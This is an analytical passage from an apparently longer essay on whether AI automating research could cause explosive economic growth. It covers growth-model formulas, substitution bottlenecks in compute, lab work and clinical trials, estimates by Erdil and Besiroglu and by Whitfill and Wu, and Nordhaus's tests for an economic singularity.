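With Jones's estimate for the whole economy, raising capital's weight from 0.3 to 0.9 adds only about 0.1 percentage points to long-run growth. The gain is small because, as the economy grows, ideas get harder to find much faster than machines accumulate.

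The formula no longer holds when *λa* reaches 1 − *φ*. The feedback is then strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, and growth doesn't settle at a steady rate. If *λ* is 1, this can happen only when *φ* is zero or higher, because *a* cannot exceed 1. Aghion, Jones and Jones reach the same condition in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for research that needs no people. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date, but only if *φ* is above zero. The estimate of *φ* for the American economy is −2, which is the main weakness of the claim that automating research is enough for a growth explosion.

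Automating the production of goods as well makes an explosion much easier. Suppose capital has a weight *c* in making goods, so that output is *AK*<sup>*c*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*c*</sup>. Better technology now raises output twice, once directly and once by paying for more machines, which make still more output. Each 1% gain in technology eventually raises output per person by 1/(1 − *c*)%, and the formula becomes

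long-run growth rate of technology = *λn* / (1 − *φ* − *λa*/(1 − *c*))

| Capital's weight in goods | Growth if its weight in research is 0.3 | Growth if its weight in research is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37% | 0.48% |
| 1/3 | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| 0.5 | 0.42% | 0.83% |
| 0.6 | 0.44% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.50% | explosive |

These rates again assume that 1 − *φ* is 3. Neither sector has to be fully automated for growth to explode. Aghion and colleagues proved a version of this result too. The last step of their published proof was wrong, but Trammell found and corrected the mistake.

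Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base the main argument of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* on this double feedback. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year. In their model, output buys all research input, so *a* is 1. They take *λ*/(1 − *φ*) to be 0.32, based on work by Bloom and colleagues. They find that growth turns hyperbolic if *c* exceeds 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. If AI could replace every worker, doubling the machines, buildings and AI workers should double output without any new ideas. That would make *c* equal to 1, which is above the threshold.

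They also argue that growth could explode without any new technology. From the computation they think a human brain performs, they estimate that the hardware for an AI worker would cost about $15,000. If such a worker were as productive as the average American, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year just by adding AI workers. But they concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used if each worker needs ten times as much computation, as some estimates of the brain suggest.

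### How a scarce input limits the total

The last two formulas assume an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and people, so enough machines can always make up for a shortage of people. Many research tasks do not work like that. For example, a chemist with a million hypotheses and one laboratory still has to run the experiments to test them.

Let *M* be AI labour and *H* everything in research that AI cannot supply, such as laboratory work or some kinds of human judgement. Both start at 1 and have equal weights. With an elasticity of substitution *σ*, research input is

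*R* = (½*H*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + ½*M*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>)<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

If *σ* is 0.5, both inner exponents are −1 and the equation simplifies to

*R* = 2 / (1/*H* + 1/*M*)

As AI labour grows without limit, 1/*M* shrinks to nothing. With *H* still at 1, research input approaches 2 and can never exceed it. For any *σ* below one, the term with *M* vanishes in the same way, which leaves ½ raised to the power *σ*/(*σ* − 1). The limit is therefore

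maximum research input = 2<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>

| Elasticity of substitution | AI labour up 10-fold | AI labour up 100-fold | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.714 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI labour brings most of the possible gain. Near 0.7, raising the elasticity by just 0.014 raises the limit from 5.0 to 5.7. At 0.9, the limit is so high that it doesn't matter for a long time.

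With a bottleneck, the first example also looks optimistic. When 1 − *φ* is 3, unlimited AI labour eventually raises technology by 26% if research input can only double, and by 78% if it can rise 5.7-fold.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, without assuming equal weights. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that take a share *s* of spending, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so at an elasticity *σ* of 0.5, infinitely productive software would add 2% to output. Cognitive work that a computer could do might account for a third of GDP. If AI became infinitely productive at all of it, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, the value they prefer, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level at 0.75.

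### Moving resources to the scarce tasks

This limit assumes a fixed amount of the scarce input, but cheap AI frees money to buy more of it. If half of a laboratory's budget went on work that AI now does for free, the laboratory can spend that half on more experiments. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, *H* doubles, so the limit rises from 2 to 4. In general, the power changes from *σ*/(1 − *σ*) to 1/(1 − *σ*).

 

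*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) allows for this. Its model divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and lets a laboratory with a fixed budget move its spending between them. In the main example, the elasticity is 0.5, and machines do half of the tasks and take a third of the budget. Making machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. If AI improves only half of those tasks, because the rest are done by equipment such as microscopes and telescopes, the factor is 1.44.

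Taking over human tasks matters far more. The next table, calculated from Benjamin Jones's formula, shows the effect of infinitely productive machines.

| Share of current human tasks that machines take over | Initial speed-up in progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 75% | 36-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of the human tasks, however productive the machines are. Beyond that point, the more tasks they take over, the less productive they need to be. Machines that take over 60% of the tasks must become about 100 times as productive for a tenfold speed-up, but machines that take over 80% need only become about ten times as productive.

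These are initial speed-ups, and they shrink as new ideas become harder to find. With 1 − *φ* at 3, even the 225-fold increase would eventually make technology only about six times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Benjamin Jones warns of a second bottleneck, outside the laboratory. If drug design improves quickly while construction barely improves, construction holds back the growth of the whole economy.

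The model's most doubtful assumption is that wages and prices stay fixed. One laboratory can hire more experimenters at the going wage, but if every laboratory tries to, they bid up experimenters' pay. Benjamin Jones defends the assumption by noting that research is only about 3% of the economy. That helps if people outside research can quickly learn the scarce tasks; otherwise, the true limit is closer to 2 than to 4.

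Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for the whole economy relies on the same movement of resources. If AI makes 90% of tasks practically free and the elasticity is 0.5, workers and equipment move into the remaining 10%, and output rises 100-fold, compared with tenfold if they stayed put. A 100-fold rise is growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, but 17% if it takes 30, which is below their threshold for explosive growth. They consider this argument less robust than their others, partly because it requires an enormous amount of computing power. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could have run at most 100 million human-level AI workers.

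### Automating the remaining tasks over time

In the cases so far, the share of tasks that AI can do rises once and then stays fixed. Aghion and colleagues also study automation that keeps advancing. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, human researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The number of researchers on each remaining task then rises every year, even if the total number never changes, so growth is faster but steady.

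Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, illustrates this with an imaginary world in which everyone is an inventor. Technology advances in steps. Each step multiplies the energy people can use by ten and takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the last. The population grows by 0.7% a year, so it doubles every century and each step takes a century. If machines take over 2.3% of the tasks people still do each year, the number of people available for each remaining human task grows by 3% a year, so a step takes 23 years. Steps continue to take 23 years even after a century, when machines do 90% of the tasks.

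Full automation changes the pattern. If robots do all the inventing, and their number rises tenfold with each step while the work each step requires only doubles, then each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first step takes 100 years, the second takes 20 and the third takes four, and all the steps after the first take 25 years in total.

Growth stays steady only if machines remain plentiful. Clancy's steps imply a *φ* of about 0.7. With *φ* at −2 and the same rates of automation and population growth, technology would grow by 1% a year and the stock of machines by 1.7%, too slowly to keep up with the 3% growth in people per task. Machines would then become the bottleneck, and growth would be slower still.

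A more serious objection is that the pace of automation need not stay constant. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of AI research that only humans can do shrinks as AI technology improves, so progress and automation speed each other up. In Aghion and colleagues' equation, with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1 − *φ* at 3, growth would explode even if the last task were never automated, as long as each 1% gain in technology cut the human-only share by more than 1.5% and machines stayed plentiful.

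In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks elsewhere produces infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The result depends mostly on that condition, since the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated.

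Jones and Tonetti try to base the pace of automation on history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most TFP growth since 1950 came from giving more tasks to these fast-improving machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, TFP growth since then would have been 87% lower.

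They then simulate a future in which output pays for research, and research makes machines better in every sector. In the first version, automation continues at the average pace of American business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

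Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, Φ. In the long run, each 1% of growth in total output pays for enough research to raise output per person by Φ%. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last, and output per person eventually grows at a rate of Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is the population growth rate. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The estimates of Φ are 0.95 for the business version and 2.06 for the computer version.

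If the population grows by 1% a year, a feedback of 0.95 gives eventual growth of 19% a year, compared with 9% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.8. The data are not precise enough to distinguish between these feedback values. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between the rates of progress of machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

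The other main objection is that AI may automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier than they allow. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. But the two simulations produce very different results with the same elasticity, 0.3. Strong bottlenecks delay the growth explosion, but the length of the delay depends on the speed of automation.

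### Inputs that output cannot buy

The case for explosive growth is weakest where it requires every important input to grow. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 applies to the combined weight of the inputs that investment can increase. If another input is fixed and hard to replace, that combined weight falls as the economy grows.

For example, suppose the expandable inputs start with a weight of 0.9, a fixed input has the other 0.1, and the elasticity between them is 0.5. The economy starts well above the threshold, but once the expandable inputs have grown a little more than fourfold, their weight has dropped to 0.68 and the acceleration stops. With an elasticity of one, their weight would have stayed at 0.9.

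Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and physical capital the most likely bottlenecks. They note that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that cities cover only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, and they see no firm reason why the stock of machines and buildings could not grow two or three times as fast with AI's help. These figures leave room for a burst of explosive growth, though perhaps a short one, because at 30% a year output grows 100-fold in less than 18 years.

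*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the inputs that could stay scarce in AI research: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI systems. Even within this field, it is unclear how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that computing power and research labour replace each other easily in one model and hardly at all in another.

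Some limits would remain even if AI could do every task. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have made modest gains and face limits set by thermodynamics. AI might avoid the years that people spend learning what earlier researchers knew. But if good ideas are running out, being better at research would not increase the number left to find.

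### What past acceleration says about AI

The old feedback loop between population and ideas has the same condition for acceleration as Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Population growth accelerated if *λ*/(1 − *φ*) was greater than land's share in production. With AI workers, growth accelerates if the same ratio is greater than the combined weight of the inputs that stay fixed. People were the scarce research input for most of history, and better technology fed more of them. AI would restore this link between better technology and more researchers if output could be used to buy more AI researchers.

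History therefore suggests that growth could accelerate again if the inputs that remain scarce, such as laboratories, computing power and energy, can also expand with output. If they cannot, another bottleneck would replace the one AI removed. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate the odds of this. The growth rate rose about 30-fold after farming spread, before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. From this they derive a 40% chance that a new bottleneck would appear before the growth rate rose another tenfold. They settle on a lower chance after looking at particular inputs. A single past bottleneck is very little evidence for either number.

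The parallel is also weak because the old loop would not have accelerated at all at the modern estimate of *φ*. If institutions or a one-off break caused much of the speed-up around 1800, more researchers alone would not repeat it. We also cannot infer from the past how fast an AI loop would run, because families take decades to raise a new generation, while a factory can build chips in months.

Steady growth since 1870 does not rule out an acceleration, because the old feedback loop no longer worked in the richest countries. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that growth could speed up after 150 years at about 2%, although weak links would probably slow the change.

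Computers are a better test, because output can buy them and they have already taken over many research tasks. Charles Jones notes that a desktop machine now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. This is good evidence that cheap computation alone does not make growth explode. It is much weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly every task, because the models also predict little or no acceleration while people remain essential. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything is indistinguishable for the first 75 years from one that never does.

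## How scarce, and how replaceable, are the other inputs to research?

In American research as a whole, people and research capital are fairly hard to substitute for each other. For AI research, estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power range from not at all to very easily. Money can buy more laboratories and computers, but it can't always shorten experiments whose steps must happen in order, and clinical trials can take years. AI that did all the thinking would therefore speed up mathematics and software much more than medicine.

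### Research capital

Most studies of research count only people or total spending. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added the stock of research capital, which ranges from office computers to the Very Large Telescope. They estimated this stock from American R&D investment, assuming it loses 15% of its value each year. They compared capital and researchers with the number of new patent applications from 1968 to 2019.

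Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and researchers rely partly on changes in how research spending is divided between them. When capital grows faster than the number of researchers, its share of spending rises if it replaces people easily and falls if it doesn't, because extra capital is then worth less without people to use it. After allowing for changes in the productivity of both inputs, Growiec and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8.

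A shortage of capital would therefore eventually limit what AI researchers could do, but the limit could be high. If capital and labour start with equal weights, unlimited labour raises research input fivefold at an elasticity of 0.7 and 16-fold at 0.8. If capital starts with a weight of one third, as Growiec and colleagues assumed in their main estimates, the limits are 13-fold and 81-fold.

Counting capital also seems to change the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Patent applications grew 3.2% a year, faster than the number of researchers (2.1%) but slightly slower than capital (3.4%). The combined productivity of capital and researchers rose and fell over the decades without a lasting decline. Growiec and colleagues conclude that researchers have been short of capital rather than ideas.

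But this result depends on using patents to measure ideas. When Growiec and colleagues used TFP growth instead, the elasticity was about 0.6, and the productivity of both researchers and capital fell by roughly 3% a year. Percentage growth therefore became harder to sustain even after they counted capital.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that American firms find at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before. But it too measures ideas by patents, so the same caution applies.

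The capital estimate is also only indirect evidence about laboratory equipment, because it includes all R&D investment. Figures on equipment alone show how much laboratories spend on it, but not how easily people could replace it.

### Equipment costs in different fields

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that equipment and software make up about 4% of direct research spending at American universities. In 2020 the share was 14% in chemistry, 15% in materials science and physics, and between 7% and 11% in branches of engineering.

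They estimated a much larger role for capital in deep learning, the kind of AI that uses large neural networks. They compared the performance of 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 with the computing power each model used and its developers' skill, which they inferred from publication records. Across two vision tasks, 1% more computing power went with about 0.15% faster progress, and 1% more skill with about 0.28%. Capital's weight is its share of the total, 0.15/(0.15 + 0.28), or roughly a third. Estimates ranged from 29% to 44%.

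They calculated that if all American research relied on capital this heavily, productivity growth would rise to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year, up to twice its average since 1948. But they assumed a *φ* of 0.5, which means ideas become harder to find only slowly. With that *φ* and 1% population growth, their formula gives long-run growth of 0.9% a year when capital's share is 6%, the average for science and engineering, and 2.2% when it is 35%. With a *φ* of −2, which fits the American economy better, the same increase in capital's share raises growth from 0.14% to only 0.22%.

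Computing power has since become more important in AI research. Tom Cunningham and colleagues collected newer figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. By 2024, researchers' salaries were only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. That year, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for the final training of released models. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

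AI labour also uses chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, AI could keep improving its own software without any new hardware. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. In their model, if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above one, progress can explode on a fixed stock of chips when *λ* + *φ* is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below one, progress explodes only when *φ* alone is greater than 1. But then a constant number of human researchers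 would also be enough to cause an explosion, which they consider implausible.

They looked at how AI companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers. If the relative price of computing power halves and a company doubles the amount it uses per researcher, the elasticity of substitution is one. A larger response means the two are easier to substitute for each other.

Their 27 yearly observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used to train models, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

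In one version of the model, the input is total computing power, and in the other it is the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The distinction matters because an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one.

An invented example shows how this choice can reverse the answer. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. That implies an elasticity of two. But suppose the company's largest model also needs 100 times as much computing power as before. A full-scale experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages. If the company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, the implied elasticity is zero.

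Whitfill and Wu's estimates differ in the same way.

| Data or method | Elasticity with total computing power | Elasticity with full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

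The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the negative estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

Whitfill and Wu say the results for total computing power consistently show that researchers can easily substitute for it. The estimate of 0.89 is an exception, but it is too close to one to show that researchers and computing power are hard to substitute for each other.

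The estimates near zero are weaker than their consistency suggests. In the data, research computing power is always a third of training computing power, so the number of full-scale experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied. Later figures for OpenAI show nine times as much computing power going to experiments as to final training runs, which also casts doubt on the assumption of one third. The companies may also have bought more chips because they expected larger models to work better, not because chips had become cheaper.

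Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, possibly with AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. The answer also matters for models of automation that don't consider whether a shortage of experiments could stop progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, covers only how well AI thinking replaces human thinking.

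### Would a fixed elasticity have stopped past progress?

A low elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is hard to reconcile with the history of AI. Under the formula, if a fixed stock of chips limits what more researchers can achieve, a fixed number of researchers also limits what more chips can achieve. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold in a decade. If chips and researchers were so hard to substitute for each other, extra chips should have become almost worthless long ago.

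For example, suppose researchers and computing power each start with half of the budget, and over a decade the number of researchers grows 100-fold while computing power grows a millionfold. With an elasticity of 0.7, computing power's share of the budget should fall to about 2%. Instead, AI companies spend a large part of their research budgets on computing power.

One reply is that the number of useful experiments has grown much less than total computing power. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power used for the largest model. If an AI company's largest model and its total computing power both grow a millionfold, it can run no more useful experiments than before, so it has to keep buying chips to maintain the same number of experiments per researcher. The growth in spending could therefore be consistent with a low elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments.

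Another reply is that better tools have made each researcher more productive, so effective labour has kept up with computing power. In the example, each researcher would have to become 10,000 times as productive in a decade, which is hard to believe.

Another objection is that an AI company whose staff thought ten times more slowly would surely make slower progress, and it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at the speed of today's researchers. But companies choose how many chips to buy. If their researchers couldn't use more chips, they would spend the money on staff instead. High salaries and strong demand for chips suggest that both are scarce now, so more thinking should still help for a while, even if its value later falls.

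The limit might also apply in only one direction. A company with more computers can test more designs by brute force without more thinking, but if it adds only thinking, it may eventually run out of ways to design better experiments. Past growth in computing power would then be little evidence of how much AI labour could achieve without more chips. Whitfill and Wu's formula cannot represent a one-way limit, because it treats both inputs alike.

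AI could raise the limit by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill, expressing the results as a multiplier on computing power. Since OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. In one set of assumptions in the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the figure was about 8 points. When it is changed to 4.6, better choices alone keep progress accelerating in 88% of simulations, up from 51%.

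*TasteVal* calls this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the recent rate of improvement will continue. This is reasonable evidence that AI is getting better at saving computing power, but weak evidence that the savings could continue without limit.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with unlimited chips, a project may not be able to use unlimited researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

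Standard growth models allow for some duplication of research effort by setting *λ* below 1, but they place no limit on how fast research can go. If *λ* is 3/4, a million times as many researchers make progress about 32,000 times as fast, so a year's progress takes 17 minutes. Trammell considers such extrapolations implausible. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

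Trammell therefore proposes that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for dividing and coordinating work. For example, an accurate simulator of a production line lets engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more agents.

This differs from a shortage of computing power because more chips may not help. Suppose a project needs six experiments that each take a month and depend on the result of the one before. With 100 times as many chips, researchers could try 100 versions of each experiment, but the project would still take six months. Faster chips or a method with fewer steps would shorten it.

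The difficulty of coordinating researchers also limits research. AI agents can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so replacing people with AI could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one AI system tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that 100 Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

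Whether this limit stops an explosion depends on how quickly people and AI systems find better ways to divide the work. If these methods improve as fast as research inputs grow, the standard models' results still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, though less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

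Trammell is right that some limit must exist at any given time, but has no estimate of where it is. We can learn little about the limit from past growth, because a lack of researchers was probably the tighter constraint. One could test for it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

Delays can also prevent growth from becoming infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth would require infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, which is impossible if every round takes at least a day, however large each improvement is.

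Growth can still be extremely fast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies a model with a fixed delay in the feedback between technology and research. Technology never becomes infinite, but if the feedback is strong enough, growth keeps accelerating. With a feedback strength of two, the level of technology is roughly squared after each delay, going for example from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The length of the delay matters a great deal, because a decade has room for 120 delays of one month but only two of five years.

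### Laboratory work, trials and data

Laboratory costs limit how much research gains when AI does the thinking, as an example from materials science shows. At the field's average share, equipment takes $150,000 of a $1 million budget. Suppose half of the remaining $850,000 pays for planning, calculation and analysis, and half for preparing samples and running machines. If AI does the planning, calculation and analysis for free, the same research costs $575,000, so the original budget pays for 1.7 times as much. If the manual work were also automated at no cost, the budget would pay for 6.7 times as much.

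These figures assume that researchers need the same equipment for each project. Researchers could gain more if better analysis let them learn as much from fewer experiments. They would gain less if instrument makers couldn't keep up with demand and raised their prices.

Cost shares don't show how long a project takes. The next example uses an imaginary drug that takes ten years to develop, because real projects vary widely in length.

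| Change | Design | Laboratory and animal tests | Clinical trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Design ten times as fast | 0.2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 8.2 years |
| Instant design | 0 | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Instant design and tests twice as fast | 0 | 1 year | 6 years | 7 years |
| The same, with trials a third shorter | 0 | 1 year | 4 years | 5 years |

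Making design ten times as fast shortens the project by 18%, and making it instant shortens the project by only 20%, or two years. Shortening the trials by a third also saves two years.

AI could still increase the number of new drugs without making each one arrive much sooner. If it raised the share of candidates that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. AI could also design many more candidates, but testing them would take more patients, doctors and hospitals.

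Data can be a bottleneck even in research that needs no laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of the apparent progress in AI algorithms has come from better data. Filtering existing text probably gives a one-off gain, but AI systems could help create new training tasks and check the answers. Other researchers they cite argue that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. AI companies publish very little about what they spend on data, so it is hard to tell how scarce data is.

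### From mathematics to medicine

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work first in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, games and software. The table compares five kinds of research by the input most likely to limit each one if AI did all the thinking. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above, because few of these limits have been measured directly.

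| Field | Scarcest input | What would make it less scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computing power to find and check proofs | More or faster chips |
| Making existing software more efficient | Remaining room for improvement | New designs |
| Developing leading AI models | Large experiments | More chips, or small experiments that predict large ones |
| Chemistry and materials science | Instruments and manual work | More laboratories, robots and better simulations |
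| Clinical medicine | Patients and time | Earlier signs that a treatment works |

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof on its own. AI has already produced new results in mathematics. Software is also easy to test, but some improvements soon run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed on that chip.

It is harder to say how much chips limit AI development. If small experiments are enough, AI researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they have. If they need experiments close to the size of the largest models, progress will depend much more on the supply of chips.

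Laboratory sciences could expand a good deal if money were the only limit. In materials science, equipment is such a small share of the budget that buying ten times as much at current prices would raise total spending only 2.35-fold if nothing else changed. But each experiment would still take as long, and people or robots would have to run the extra machines.

Clinical medicine has the least to gain from faster thinking alone. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, unless researchers can instead measure an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

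## Have the tests picked up an acceleration from AI so far?

Economy-wide statistics up to 2026 show no acceleration from AI, although American GDP leaves out much of the income of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Direct measures of research show a very large speed-up in mathematics and a much smaller one, if any, in AI development. In other sciences, AI saves researchers time, but many have a growing backlog of untested ideas.

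### A model of an economic singularity

Nordhaus first circulated a set of tests for an approaching "economic singularity" in 2015 and published the final version in 2021. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, not a date at which output becomes infinite.

In his model, the economy makes one good from labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Information capital improves at a constant rate *h*, and people invest a constant share of output in more of it. If the number of workers grows at a rate *n* and capital's share of income is *α*, then

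growth of output = *α*(*h* + growth of capital) + (1 − *α*)*n*

How capital's share, *α*, changes depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is below one, capital's share falls towards zero and output per worker eventually stops growing. If it is exactly one, growth is steady.

If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises towards 100%, and output grows at nearly *h* plus the growth rate of capital. Output then grows faster than capital, so investing the same share of output increases the capital stock by a larger percentage each year. If *h* is 10% and capital is initially growing by 10% a year, output grows by 20%. About seven years later, capital grows by 20% a year and output by 30%. After another seven years, capital grows by 40% a year and output by 50%.

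Nordhaus simulated this case with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth rises past the top of his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200% a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income is shrinking towards zero.

The acceleration in this model comes from machines replacing labour in production. It doesn't depend on AI making research faster, because *h* never changes. The tests could therefore miss the early stages of an acceleration that began in research.

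Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards goods with fast-improving technology, which would raise total growth. He compared 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The share of spending on the categories whose prices fell fastest declined slightly, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This effect is small compared with the one Trammell's argument about new goods requires, but comparing broad categories can miss shifts from old goods to new ones within a category.

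### The original results

The other six tests look for signs that information capital is taking over production. The table gives the results from Nordhaus's 2017 revision.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above one | Close to one, on an uncertain side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | TFP growth well below its 1950s peak | Negative |
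| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Ratio of capital to output | Rising ever faster | Fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rose, mainly through intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden productivity growth | Faster TFP growth outside information technology | No broad increase | Negative |

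The last test addresses the claim that statisticians underestimate how quickly computers and software improve. If they do, the industries that buy computers are getting better equipment than the figures show, and their measured TFP should grow faster. Their measured TFP did not grow faster, at least up to 2014.

Even the two positive results implied that an acceleration was far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent trend of 0.47 percentage points a year, the American share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock.

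Nordhaus acknowledged that economists did not understand well why capital's share had risen, and that it would take more research to show whether better computers had contributed. Some economists suspect that a good part of the rise comes from housing or from errors in the data.

### The tests with data for 2025 and 2026

Productivity growth still shows no acceleration. On the official figures, American TFP grew by 1.0% a year between 2019 and 2025, the same as Nordhaus's figure for 2000–14.

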